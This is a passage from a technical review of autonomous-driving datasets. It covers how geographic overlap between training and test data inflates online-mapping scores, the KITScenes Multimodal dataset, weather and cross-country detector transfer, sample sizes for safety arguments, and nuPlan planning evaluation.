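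*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measured how many validation and test frames were recorded close to a training frame. In nuScenes, 79% of validation frames and 86% of test frames were within 5 m of one. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45% and 42%. Yuan and colleagues compared the areas within 30 m of the cars and found that 85% of the validation area in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2 also appeared in the training data. Argoverse 2 was worse in this respect than the first Argoverse, which kept training and test locations apart.

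Lilja and colleagues then split both datasets by location and retrained the models. One split puts different streets from the same cities in the training and test sets, and a stricter one separates whole cities or districts.

| Model | Dataset | Official split | New streets | New cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| StreamMapNet | nuScenes | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
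| MapTRv2 | Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| StreamMapNet | Argoverse 2 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

On nuScenes, the score fell by almost two thirds. The nuScenes score in the last column still overstates performance in a new city, because the test districts are in Singapore and the training data included another part of Singapore as well as Boston.

Two observations suggest that scores fall on a geographic split because of memorisation, not just because the test is harder. When trained on the official split, MapTR predicted a side road that was not visible to any camera, and lane dividers hidden behind trucks and barriers. It uses input from a single moment, so it had no earlier views of them from the same drive.

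In the second case, the team trained MapTRv2 on about four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the official split but by at most 0.7 on new streets. The extra frames mainly helped the network memorize the roads it was trained on.

Models did much worse on new streets in nuScenes than in Argoverse 2, and memorisation doesn't explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to Argoverse 2's sharper, higher-mounted cameras and its six cities. Chen and colleagues inspected failures on nuScenes and found that the networks usually detected the road elements but put them in the wrong place. That would be consistent with nuScenes having too few different roads for networks to learn to judge distance from images. MapTracker scored 40.3 on nuScenes and 71.3 on Argoverse 2 under Yuan's geographic split, so better methods still help on unfamiliar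 streets.

The new splits hardly changed the order of the models, but they did change some conclusions about model design. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well had raised its nuScenes score from 56.6 to 59.8, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain from this on new streets. Researchers had partly been selecting design choices that helped a network recognise where it was.

### 3D edges, signal links and changed roads

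Argo AI stored the 3D lane edges in Argoverse 2's map to the nearest centimetre. A network can learn lane width from these edges, and their heights matter on hills, where a flat map doesn't line up with the camera image. According to Wilson and colleagues, the sensor recordings also come with a grid of ground heights at 30 cm spacing, finer than the 1 m spacing in the first Argoverse.

OpenLane-V2 (2023) added labels to existing recordings from nuScenes and Argoverse 2 that link lanes to the lanes that follow them, and traffic lights and signs to the lanes they control. At a junction with a red arrow for the left-turn lane and a green light for the lane going straight, whether a car should stop depends on which light controls its lane, so detecting both lights is not enough. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues point out in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) that OpenLane-V2 marks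 the lights and signs as 2D boxes in the image, so their positions in space are missing.

None of these labels shows what happens when a stored map is out of date. Argo AI's *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) addresses that question with about 1,000 scenes, about 200 of which contain real changes to the road. Real changes are rare, so Lambert and Hays trained their detectors on artificially altered maps and found that the detectors could also recognise real changes.

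A test in which a fifth of the scenes contain a change makes a detector look more useful than it would be on the road. Suppose a detector catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm in 10% of unchanged scenes. In a set with 200 changed and 800 unchanged scenes, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones. If only one scene in a thousand had changed, fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

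A network could instead take the old map as an input and correct it. *Mind the map!* (2023) describes MapEX, a version of MapTRv2 that receives an existing map along with the camera images. On nuScenes, MapTRv2 alone scored 61.5. With the same number of passes through the training data, MapEX scored 84.8 when some elements of the existing map had shifted, 70.9 when every point had added noise, and 76.2 when the map contained only road boundaries. The 76.2 exaggerates how much the map helped with other elements, because MapEX could copy the boundaries and reached an average precision of 99.9 on them. The errors were also artificial, and a repainted junction may be harder to correct than a shifted line.

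### KITScenes Multimodal: what a complete map contains

By 2024, scores on the older tests were levelling off. In their guide to dataset design, Schwarzkopf and colleagues show little progress on Argoverse 2 after MapTracker, although the predicted maps still lacked most of what a self-driving car needs. They considered adding labels to Argoverse 2 but decided to record new data because they wanted irregular European streets, longer sensor range and images accurate enough to match a detailed 3D map.

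The result was KITScenes Multimodal, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which also co-produced KITTI. It has 2,079 scenes, or 11.8 hours, from Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen. Its maps cover 60 km² and distinguish 29 classes of road feature, such as dashed lines and kerbs, and 120 classes of traffic sign. Traffic lights, signs and poles have 3D positions precise enough to project onto the correct pixels in the camera images, and the map links each light and sign to the lanes it governs.

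Annotators drew the road surface from aerial photographs with a resolution of up to 6 cm, then located lights and signs from the car's lidar and cameras. Drawing and checking took about 10,000 hours, or 160 hours per km². The team tested the maps by letting a car drive itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system that reads the same map format.

The split is geographic, with test scenes more than 50 m from all others and validation scenes more than 40 m from training scenes. Because the models map 30 m in each direction, a short strip of road can still appear in both training and validation views, but the overlap is tiny compared with that in nuScenes. The team also withholds the test-area maps, whereas every earlier benchmark of this kind had public test maps.

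Schwarzkopf and colleagues trained four models on the new data. They added a component that predicts the links to two of them, StreamMapNet and MapQR. SDTagNet also takes an ordinary navigation map from OpenStreetMap as input. All scores are average precision on the validation set.

| Map elements (classes) | MapTRv2 | SDTagNet | StreamMapNet | MapQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings and borders (9) | 7.6 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
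| Lane centrelines (2) | 28.2 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Kerbs, walls and similar (5) | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| Traffic lights (3) | 8.1 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Traffic signs (18) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Arrows and symbols on the road (9) | 11.6 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| All 46 classes | 8.2 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

### Why the scores are so low

MapTRv2 scored 55.2 on new streets in Argoverse 2 and 8.2 here. Part of the drop comes from weighting all 46 classes equally in the average, because 18 of them are traffic signs, on which all the models do very poorly. Without signs, MapTRv2's mean would be 12.2.

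The finer classes also make familiar elements harder. The network must now tell dashed lane dividers from solid ones, which the older tests did not require, and a well-placed line with the wrong type counts as one miss and one false detection. The lane-marking score also averages common elements, such as road borders, with rare ones, such as double lines that are solid on one side and dashed on the other. For centrelines, the network only has to distinguish cycle lanes from other lanes, and centrelines have the best scores in the table.

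The scoring rule also works poorly for signs. If a camera network misjudges distance by 2 m, the predicted points of a line running straight ahead shift along the line and so stay close to it, but a predicted sign is 2 m from the real one, which counts as a miss at every threshold.

The amount of training probably explains less. Each model made six passes through the training data, which contain about 250,000 frames at ten per second. MapTRv2 also made six passes through Argoverse 2, with 110,000 frames, and scored 67.4 on the official split. Chen and colleagues later trained it four times as long, on cleaner labels, and gained only 3.5 points. Still, a network may need far more examples to learn rare signs than lane dividers, and the models were designed for the older, simpler task.

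Even centrelines score only about half as much as the three older classes did on new streets in Argoverse 2, so the new classes can't explain the whole drop. The irregular streets may well account for some of the rest. The most useful missing experiment is to train the same models on KITScenes with only dividers, boundaries and crossings. If MapTRv2 scored around 50, the new classes would explain most of the drop, whereas a score of 20 would mean that the streets or the training explained most of it.

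The links are somewhat easier to judge, because a link can count even if its lane is slightly out of place. The team first pairs predicted elements with true ones for the best overall fit, then scores the links. The two models that predict links scored 26.1 and 28.2, so errors in position don't fully explain why the models get links wrong.

### The dispute over pre-built maps

The strongest practical argument for pre-built maps is range. A network that maps 50 m ahead covers 3.6 seconds of driving at 50 km/h, less than half of an 8-second forecast. Extending the range makes the predicted map worse. On new streets in Argoverse 2, Yuan and colleagues found that MapTR's score fell from 51.1 to 40.2 when the range grew from 30 to 50 m, even though they used more lenient thresholds for the longer range. Memory helps with hidden roads only if the car has already seen them, but a stored map can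 include roads that are new to the car.

Traffic rules are a second reason. A car has to identify which light applies to its lane, and the KITScenes results suggest that current networks often fail to do this. Such a mistake is more dangerous than misplacing a lane edge by 50 cm.

However, at 160 hours per km², mapping a city of 300 km² would take 48,000 hours, or about 27 people working for a year. That rate comes from a university team that drew an unusually detailed map. A company with better tools could be faster, but updating the map would add more hours. Schwarzkopf and colleagues write in their guide to dataset design that reliable automatic labelling of maps remains an open problem.

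KITScenes gives a rough idea of how quickly maps go out of date. Its aerial photographs date from 2023 and 2024, and its recordings from 2025 and 2026. The team set aside 130 scenes, about 5% of the distance driven, because the road had changed since the mapping. The team chose its scenes by hand and updated some of the maps, so this figure isn't a measured rate of change, but it is too much for a car to ignore. A stored map also helps only where one exists, and only while the car knows its position precisely.

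These limits matter more to carmakers that want to sell cars that drive themselves anywhere than to robotaxi companies, which can map one city at a time. *MapNeXt* described an industry trend in early 2024 to "trade perception for HD map". Nvidia released a large collection of driving recordings in October 2025 without a public map. According to Schwarzkopf and colleagues, its published plans don't include a map drawn by people.

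Other developers kept using stored maps. In 2026, Waymo's researchers improved a detector by giving it a 3D model of streets that a car had scanned beforehand. The KITScenes team describes Autoware, which drives on pre-built lane maps, as the reference software for robotaxi deployments in Japan. These examples show that stored maps remain useful to developers who can afford them, but not that the maps are necessary, because none of these developers compared the same car on the road with and without a stored map.

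Much of the recent research combines the two approaches. SDTagNet, from 2025, uses navigation maps, which already exist for most roads. Its lead over MapTRv2 on KITScenes is small, at 1.1 points, and some researchers worked on both the model and the dataset. Chen and colleagues see online mapping as a way to make stored maps cheaply, by merging the predictions from a single drive into a map of the whole route. *MapGCLR* (2026) describes two systems that build up a shared map over repeated drives. One of them, RTMap, also records how uncertain each new prediction is, which matters because a wrongly drawn lane could otherwise mislead every car that later uses the map.

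## Weather, rare objects and unfamiliar places

Online mapping models lose much of their accuracy on streets missing from their training data. Object detectors also lose accuracy when the weather, vehicles or country are unfamiliar, and the best-known datasets have little variety in any of these. KITTI was recorded in daylight in one part of Germany, and nuScenes has only 65 minutes of rain and 39 minutes of darkness.

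### Argoverse 2: variety before size

Argo AI deliberately limited its second sensor dataset to 1,000 labelled scenes of 15 seconds each, about 4.2 hours in total. "Bigger isn't always better," write Wilson and colleagues, who wanted universities to be able to handle the dataset, as with the motion dataset. Their argument is about who can take part in the research, since Waymo's detectors kept improving with far more data than any public dataset contains.

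The scenes come from the same six US cities as Argo AI's motion dataset, and the weather ranges from sun to snow. The team picked them by hand for crowds, rare objects, notable weather and behaviour such as jaywalking. To show why data from several cities matters, Wilson and colleagues point out that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit.

nuScenes has 23 classes but evaluates models on only 10. Argoverse 2 has 30 classes, and 26 of these have at least 6,000 boxes, which its team considers enough for training and testing. However, 6,000 boxes can come from few objects. At ten labels per second, a wheelchair in view for a whole 15-second scene receives 150 boxes, so 40 such wheelchairs would reach 6,000. The test set is a random 15% of the scenes, so it would include about six of the wheelchairs.

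About 14% of the boxes in Argoverse 2 are more than 75 m from the car, compared with less than 1% in nuScenes and Waymo Open. An average Argoverse 2 frame has 75 boxes, more than twice as many as in nuScenes.

Argo AI also released 20,000 lidar scenes of 30 seconds each, without object labels. This collection has 40 times as much driving as the labelled one but takes up only five times the space, because lidar data are compact. A network can still learn from it, for instance by predicting the next laser scan from the previous ones. Every scene comes with a lane map.

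### Datasets built for a missing condition

Other teams recorded places, weather or vehicles that the general datasets lacked. The sizes below come mainly from Alam and colleagues and from papers that use the datasets.

| Dataset | What it adds | Size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | A large volume of driving in China | 144 hours, 1 million lidar frames | 8,000 labelled frames for training and validation |
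| Zenseact Open | 14 European countries | 9.7 hours of video | About 42 minutes per country |
| CADC | Snow | 75 scenes, 7,000 labelled frames | Three days around one Canadian city |
| Boreas | One route in Toronto through the seasons | Over 350 km | One city |
| ACDC | Night, fog, rain and snow | 4,006 images | About 100 validation images per condition |
| K-Radar | Radar that also measures height, in bad weather | 58 scenes, 35,000 frames | Weather labels don't describe the camera's view |
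| MAN TruckScenes | A truck's viewpoint, mostly on motorways | 747 scenes | Few city scenes |
| CROWD | 238 countries and territories | 36,204 hours of dashcam video | Boxes drawn only by software |

Less than 1% of ONCE's lidar frames are labelled for training and validation, and its boxes don't identify the same object across frames, so it can't be used for tracking. It was the closest equivalent to Argo AI's unlabelled lidar dataset, which has six times as many frames and records ten per second to ONCE's two.

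In the snow and fog datasets, a weather label only roughly describes what a sensor could see. *RAF* (2026), a study of combining cameras, lidar and radar, manually sorted all 58 K-Radar scenes by image quality. The camera image was clear in 21 scenes and partly blocked by weather in 28, and no objects were visible in the other 9. Two scenes labelled "heavy snow" can thus differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how much snow sticks to the lens.

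A lidar normally keeps only the clearest peaks of each returning pulse, so some information is lost before a recording reaches the researcher. *Fog-FWL* (2026) introduces a dataset with the complete pulse shapes and reports that the usual processing discards most returns from objects in dense fog. A detector trained on ordinary point clouds can't recover those returns. The older Seeing Through Fog dataset added infrared cameras instead and, according to *FogDrive* (2026), covers about 10,000 km and has about 100,000 labels.

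Trucks need longer sensor range than the city datasets provide. A truck at 90 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay needs 103 m to stop, so labels that end at 75 m are of little use. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, describe MAN TruckScenes (2025) as the first public dataset recorded from a truck. TruckDrive followed in 2026, with 3,828 scenes recorded on US motorways using ten lidars. Sensors sit higher on a truck than on a car, which gives a better overview but makes everything look different to a detector trained on data from cars. Kroth and colleagues found no large public dataset for city buses.

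CROWD has by far the widest geographic coverage. Alam and colleagues selected 107,407 stretches of ordinary driving from YouTube videos and left out crashes, because people mostly share footage of unusual events. The videos come from 10,538 towns and cities, but only 158 of these have more than 28 hours of footage. People labelled the time of day and the type of vehicle. A standard image detector drew all the boxes, and its 80 classes leave out some vehicles, such as auto-rickshaws. CROWD can show how streets differ around the world, but an error rate measured against its boxes would partly reflect the detector's own errors.

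### German detectors and American cars

The simplest way to test a detector abroad is to train it on one dataset and run it on another. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this with the lidar detector PointRCNN on five datasets. They converted all five to KITTI's format and scored only cars, with a required overlap of 0.7. For clearly visible cars within 30 m in Waymo Open, the detector had an average precision of 85.3 when trained on Waymo data and 11.9 when trained on KITTI.

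When Wang and colleagues accepted boxes with less overlap, most of the difference between detectors trained on local data and those trained on foreign data disappeared. The foreign-trained detectors had found the cars but placed or sized the boxes badly. The team traced much of this error to differences in car size. The best-selling car in Germany was about 4 m long, while the best-selling vehicle in the US, a Ford pickup, was about 5 m. A lidar detects only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to infer the rest from the cars in its training data.

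Suppose a pickup is 5.0 m long, 2.0 m wide and 1.8 m high, and the detector draws a box of 4.2 by 1.7 by 1.5 m inside the true one. Seen from above, the overlap is 7.1/10, or 0.71, which just passes. In 3D it is 10.7/18, or 0.60, and the pickup counts as missed. On Waymo, the KITTI-trained detector likewise scores 45.2 from above but 11.9 in 3D.

To estimate how much of the loss came from size, the team replaced the size of each roughly correct box with the true one, leaving its position and heading alone. They also tried two remedies that a developer could actually use. One is a size correction, which needs only the average car dimensions in the new country:

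1. Subtract the average length, width and height of cars in the old dataset from those in the new one.
2. Add the differences to every labelled box in the old dataset, and stretch or shrink the laser points inside to fit.
3. Continue training the detector on these altered scenes.

The other remedy is to continue training on ten labelled scenes from the new place. The table gives 3D average precision for clearly visible cars within 30 m.

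| Tested on | Trained on KITTI | With size correction | With ten local scenes | With true sizes | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 |
| Argoverse 1 | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 65.7 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 38.1 |

On Waymo, giving the KITTI detector the true sizes recovered 89% of the lost accuracy, and the simple correction recovered 56%. The 89% figure overstates the role of size, because a locally trained detector also gets some sizes wrong and would also improve with true sizes. On Argoverse, the KITTI detector with true sizes even beat the local one. The simple correction is better evidence of the role of size because it uses only average sizes. The team took those averages from the new dataset's labels, but suggested that a developer could get them from car sales or registration records.

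Adding the average difference to the detector's output boxes, without further training, hardly helped on Waymo (16.2) and worsened results on Argoverse. The detector already adjusts its boxes partly to the input points, so adding the full difference overcorrects.

Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, tested a different correction: changing the size of the template box that many detectors start from and adjust to each object. A smaller template raised the KITTI score of SECOND, a detector trained on Waymo, from 16.4 to 66.8 with no retraining. This is close to a best case, because Eskandar chose the template by trying sizes on the KITTI test data. Between Waymo and nuScenes, where average car sizes are similar, the same procedure raised the score only from 18.7 to 21.3.

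Much of that remaining gap probably comes from the lidar, which has 32 beams on the nuScenes cars and 64 on Waymo's roof unit. Eskandar tested the effect of beam count more directly by removing three quarters of the beams from KITTI's recordings. On pedestrians in the thinned data, a detector trained on the full data scored 27.1, compared with 53.1 for one trained on thinned data. Randomly dropping beams during training raised the first detector's score to 51.6. Sparse data are therefore fairly easy to handle if the developer knows what the new sensor will record.

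### Cameras in new places

Camera detectors have more trouble, because they infer distance from how large an object looks. A car 1.5 m high and 20 m away is 95 pixels tall in a nuScenes front camera and 154 pixels tall in Waymo's, which has a longer focal length. A network that had learned only how size relates to distance in nuScenes would place the car in the Waymo image about 12 m away.

In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on video from a single camera and tested them on four datasets. They scored the detectors using versions of the nuScenes detection score with only three object classes.

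| Trained on nuScenes, tested on | StreamPETR | MAGneT-3D |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 17.2 |
| Lyft | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| ONCE | 12.7 | 19.1 |

StreamPETR lost more than half its score on every new dataset. It searches for objects from a fixed list of starting positions learned in training, and these positions stayed within the nuScenes camera's field of view. On ONCE, where the labelled objects spread over 92°, its detections covered only 73°. MAGneT-3D derives the starting positions from each image and corrects its distance estimates for focal length. Without the correction, its average score on the three unfamiliar datasets dropped from 18.6 to 14.8. Even with the correction, MAGneT-3D lost 43% of its score on those datasets.

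Testing a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on changes the camera, the place and the labelling rules together. Training and testing in different cities within one dataset keeps the equipment the same, as in Waymo's test between San Francisco and the more suburban Phoenix and Mountain View. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained StreamPETR on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested it in Boston, where its mAP was only 10.2. The two cities drive on opposite sides of the road and have different buildings and vehicles. Leaving out Boston also removed more than half of the training examples, so the low score isn't due to the change of city alone.

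The team then generated artificial images of Singapore's streets in the style of Boston and trained on those first, which raised the mAP to 13.1. Images generated in Singapore's own style gave 11.2, so over a third of the gain came from the extra images rather than their resemblance to Boston.

### Night, rain and snow

*BEVUDA++* (2025) describes the change between day and night as the hardest one for camera-based detectors. A test in *UP-Fuse* (2026) shows that poor images can also harm a system with lidar. Researchers trained several models on 630 daytime scenes from nuScenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. The task was to assign every lidar point to a class and an individual object. Three models that combined camera and lidar data scored 2.1 to 3.1 points lower than their own lidar-only versions, because they had learned to rely on images in daylight and still relied on them at night.

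UP-Fuse, which estimates how reliable the image features are, scored 0.1 points above its lidar-only version, so adding cameras did no harm but contributed almost nothing. The 15 scenes amount to five minutes of driving and contain no buses, trailers, construction vehicles or traffic cones, so the test can't show how the models handle any of these at night.

To study the effect of rain, Eskandar used recordings that Waymo made in mostly wet weather in Kirkland, a town near Seattle. The scores of a lidar detector trained on Waymo's clear-weather data fell from 71.2 to 55.5 for vehicles and from 67.7 to 22.2 for pedestrians. The sensors were the same but the town was different, so rain caused an unknown part of the drop.

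More surprisingly, across nine detectors, training on clear weather worked at least as well in the rain as training on Kirkland's own rainy data. Eskandar concludes that rain removes information that detectors need, and that adding rainy examples won't bring it back. A shortage of data could explain part of this result, since Kirkland's training set has 21,000 pedestrian boxes, while the fifth of Waymo's data used here has about 440,000. But a detector trained on both sets also did slightly worse than one trained only on clear weather, which supports Eskandar's explanation.

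Snow experiments seem to show the opposite. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), detectors trained on CADC scored three to seven times as high for cars in CADC's snow scenes as detectors trained on KITTI, depending on the measure. However, CADC used a different lidar with half as many beams, and the cars in its scenes are larger on average than KITTI's. A detector trained on CADC learns these differences along with the snow. The rain test used the same sensors throughout, so it is the fairer test of weather.

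Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, labelled cars in 2,050 lidar scans from northern Michigan, where snowfall is heavier than in CADC. They used software to count the snowflakes in each scan, sorted the scans by amount of snow, and ran five detectors that had not been trained on snow. Accuracy rose with heavier snowfall, and it also rose in CADC, though less steadily.

Deleting the falling snowflakes from the Michigan data raised average precision by 6.7%, so the falling snow itself was harmful. But the upward trend remained after the deletion. Cars in the snowier scans returned more laser points, and the number of points was the strongest predictor of whether a detector found a car. Yang and Bos think that snow lying on a car makes it larger and scatters light back to the sensor, whereas smooth paint reflects much of it away. Measurements on clean and snow-covered vehicles supported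 this. Yang and Bos haven't tested pedestrians, who don't collect snow in the same way.

The result also casts doubt on artificial weather. Simulated snow usually includes flakes in the air but not the snow on cars and streets, so it can make snow look purely harmful. Many tests still depend on artificial weather. *UniDA3D* (2026) uses altered copies of nuScenes images for night, haze and rain, and also tests detectors on them. In one common image benchmark, described in *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026), both rainy sets are artificial and the fog set is partly artificial.

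Simulation has a clear advantage in that it can change the weather and keep everything else the same. FogDrive, a fully simulated dataset, shows each of its scenes in clear air and at three densities of fog. It is reasonable to use such data to compare how fog affects different detectors, then check their ranking on real recordings.

### How much rain or darkness is enough?

Surveys often record weather as a yes or no, and more detailed ratings can also mislead. Liu and colleagues rate each dataset's environmental diversity by its weather, times of day, road types and number of places. For weather, they count the categories that a paper lists, so a dataset with five minutes of snow can receive the same rating as one with fifty hours. If a paper mentions diverse conditions without details, the dataset receives the median value.

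*WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway roadworks, has day and night recordings but leaves buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of the night scores because there were too few labels. The lidar detector CenterPoint scored 79.4 by day and 81.6 at night, but this doesn't show that it works better in the dark, because the two scores cover different classes.

The validation set of the original Waymo Open release probably has too few cyclists at night to measure precisely how often a detector misses them. The release's 1,000 training and validation scenes contain 620 cyclists, and 102 of the scenes are at night. If cyclists were as common at night as by day, the 202 validation scenes would have about 13 of them in the dark. Suppose each cyclist counts once, as found or missed, and the detector misses one. The observed miss rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 36%, so the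 test would not distinguish a detector that misses almost no cyclists from one that misses a third of them.

The 13 cyclists would have about 1,400 boxes, but counting boxes instead of cyclists would not make the test more reliable, because a detector that misses a cyclist in one frame will probably miss the same one a tenth of a second later.

Now suppose the detector misses 5% of cyclists by day, and the developer wants to know whether it misses 10% at night. The usual formula for the number of cyclists needed in each condition is

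n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With 0.05 and 0.10, n is about 430. At 0.62 cyclists per scene, that takes about 700 night scenes, or 3.9 hours of labelled night driving. A dataset with Waymo's share of night scenes would need 38 hours in total to include them. Recording at night on purpose is ten times cheaper, which is the main argument for specialised datasets.

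These figures are for one class in one condition, and cyclists at night in the rain would need another 430. The real requirement is somewhat higher because cyclists within one scene share street lamps and weather. Small samples can still reveal large failures, such as the two-thirds drop in the pedestrian score in Kirkland.

### Coverage as evidence of safety

Carmakers have to answer such questions when they argue that a system is safe. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which they intend it to work, for example city streets up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or rain. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, gives guidance on managing data for such safety arguments. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) turns that guidance into measurable requirements for developers.

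They distinguish requirements for the surroundings, such as countries, weather, lighting and types of road, from requirements for the labels, such as a minimum number of different objects, traffic lights or signs. Each requirement has to be traceable back to the safety goal behind it and forward to the evidence that the data meet it. For the system above, the goal of not hitting cyclists could lead to a requirement for 430 different cyclists at night in the test set, then to a count of those recorded, and then to the measured miss rate.

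Kroth and colleagues propose a way to find gaps in existing recordings. A developer lists the situations the vehicle must handle, breaks them into elements such as road layout, weather and other road users, and checks which elements the recordings contain. The developer then records what is missing and repeats the comparison. A truck developer, for instance, could use OpenStreetMap to find narrow junctions, low bridges and tram crossings, and compare them with the places where a dataset's cars drove.

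Weather is harder to check afterwards because datasets rarely describe it exactly, and historical weather services estimate it from models that may not match conditions on a particular street. Roadworks are harder still, because no comparable map lists them and a recording team can't plan to record them.

Public datasets are useful for the early steps. They have revealed dependence on car size, camera angle and daytime images, which developers can now test for, and they can show that a planned list of conditions is incomplete. But they are weak evidence about a particular vehicle, because it will have different sensors in different positions, and the transfer tests show how much that alone can change a score.

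A safety argument also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector misses 1% of cyclists by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of the cyclists it encounters are riding at night, it misses 1.9% overall, and if half are, it misses 5.5%. Datasets of hand-picked scenes can't show what the real proportion is. Ordinary dashcam footage, like that in CROWD, could give a first estimate for many countries, though its videos come from people who chose to film and upload their trips.

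Geographic coverage is also uneven. Kroth and colleagues note that of the 191 datasets with a known origin in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 48 come from Europe, half of them from Germany, and 40 from the United States. Companies can fill such gaps using their own fleets, which encounter new situations every day and which public datasets lack. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a cycle in which software flags the detector's likely mistakes on the road, annotators relabel those moments, and the company retrains the detector and redeploys it.

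## Large recordings for training and small sets for testing

In a fleet recording, the path the car took serves as a label that nobody has to draw. A planner, the model that chooses the car's own path, can learn by imitating it, so research on planning needed far more driving data than annotators could label. Testing a planner is harder because if it brakes where the recorded driver swerved, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Since about 2021, companies and universities have increasingly released very large datasets for training and small, carefully chosen ones for testing.

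### nuPlan: 1,282 hours with people at the wheel

*nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) announced Motional's dataset for planning and promised 1,500 hours of driving. The released version has 1,282 hours from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). People did all the driving, whereas most other fleets mix manual and automated driving. A planner trained on such a mix could learn to repeat the mistakes of older driving software.

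Labelling nuPlan at nuScenes' rate of two frames per second would mean labelling 9.2 million frames, 230 times as many as were labelled in nuScenes. Schwarzkopf and colleagues say human labelling is prohibitively expensive at fleet scale. Motional labelled nuPlan automatically instead, and left out night driving and heavy rain because they would have lowered the quality of the labels. Despite its size, nuPlan therefore can't be used to train planners for either condition.

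Motional's software also worked out the state of traffic lights from how cars moved. It marked a light green if cars were crossing the junction in the direction the light controls, and red if they were slowing down or waiting in the lane before it. This method can't determine a light's state when the lane is empty, and a driver who runs a red light could cause the software to mark it green.

The recordings come with a simulator for closed-loop tests. A run starts from a recorded moment and repeats four steps:

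1. The planner receives the map and the positions of other road users, and proposes a path.
2. A controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the path, and a simple model of the car computes where it ends up.
3. The other vehicles move. They either repeat their recorded paths or follow a rule that keeps them in their lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded paths.
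4. The planner receives the new situation.

If the car causes a collision or leaves the road, its score for the run can drop to zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, distance from other vehicles, keeping to the speed limit and comfort. The open-loop score measures only how closely the planned path matches the human driver's.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
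|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Image network | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver, a network trained to imitate the recorded drivers, matched their paths far better than the other planners did. It still drove worse in simulation than the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for keeping a distance from the car in front. Karnchanachari and colleagues explain that an imitating network drifts into situations that no recorded driver faced, so it has no example to follow. They also note that the simulated traffic that reacts to the planner uses nearly the same formula, which may have given the Intelligent Driver Model an advantage. That can't be the main reason it won, because it also won when the other cars repeated their recorded paths.

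Scores also varied by city. In tests with reacting traffic, UrbanDriver trained only on Las Vegas data scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

### Planning without looking at the road

nuPlan's simulator moves boxes on a map and doesn't generate new camera images, so it can't test a planner that works from cameras. Developers of such planners mostly used nuScenes. They compared the planned path with the recorded one over the next 3 seconds and counted how often it would have hit another road user.

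*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a planner could do well on this test without cameras or lidar. Its small network, AD-MLP, used the car's past path and speed instead, and its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners with sensors.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* ("ego" is the field's word for the car itself), Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path, which they thought might reveal part of the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, and added a score for how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. The two rates in the table are averages over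 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

| Planner | Cameras | Own motion | Error after 3 s | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 1.33 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.59 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.48 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.75 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.83 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.60 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

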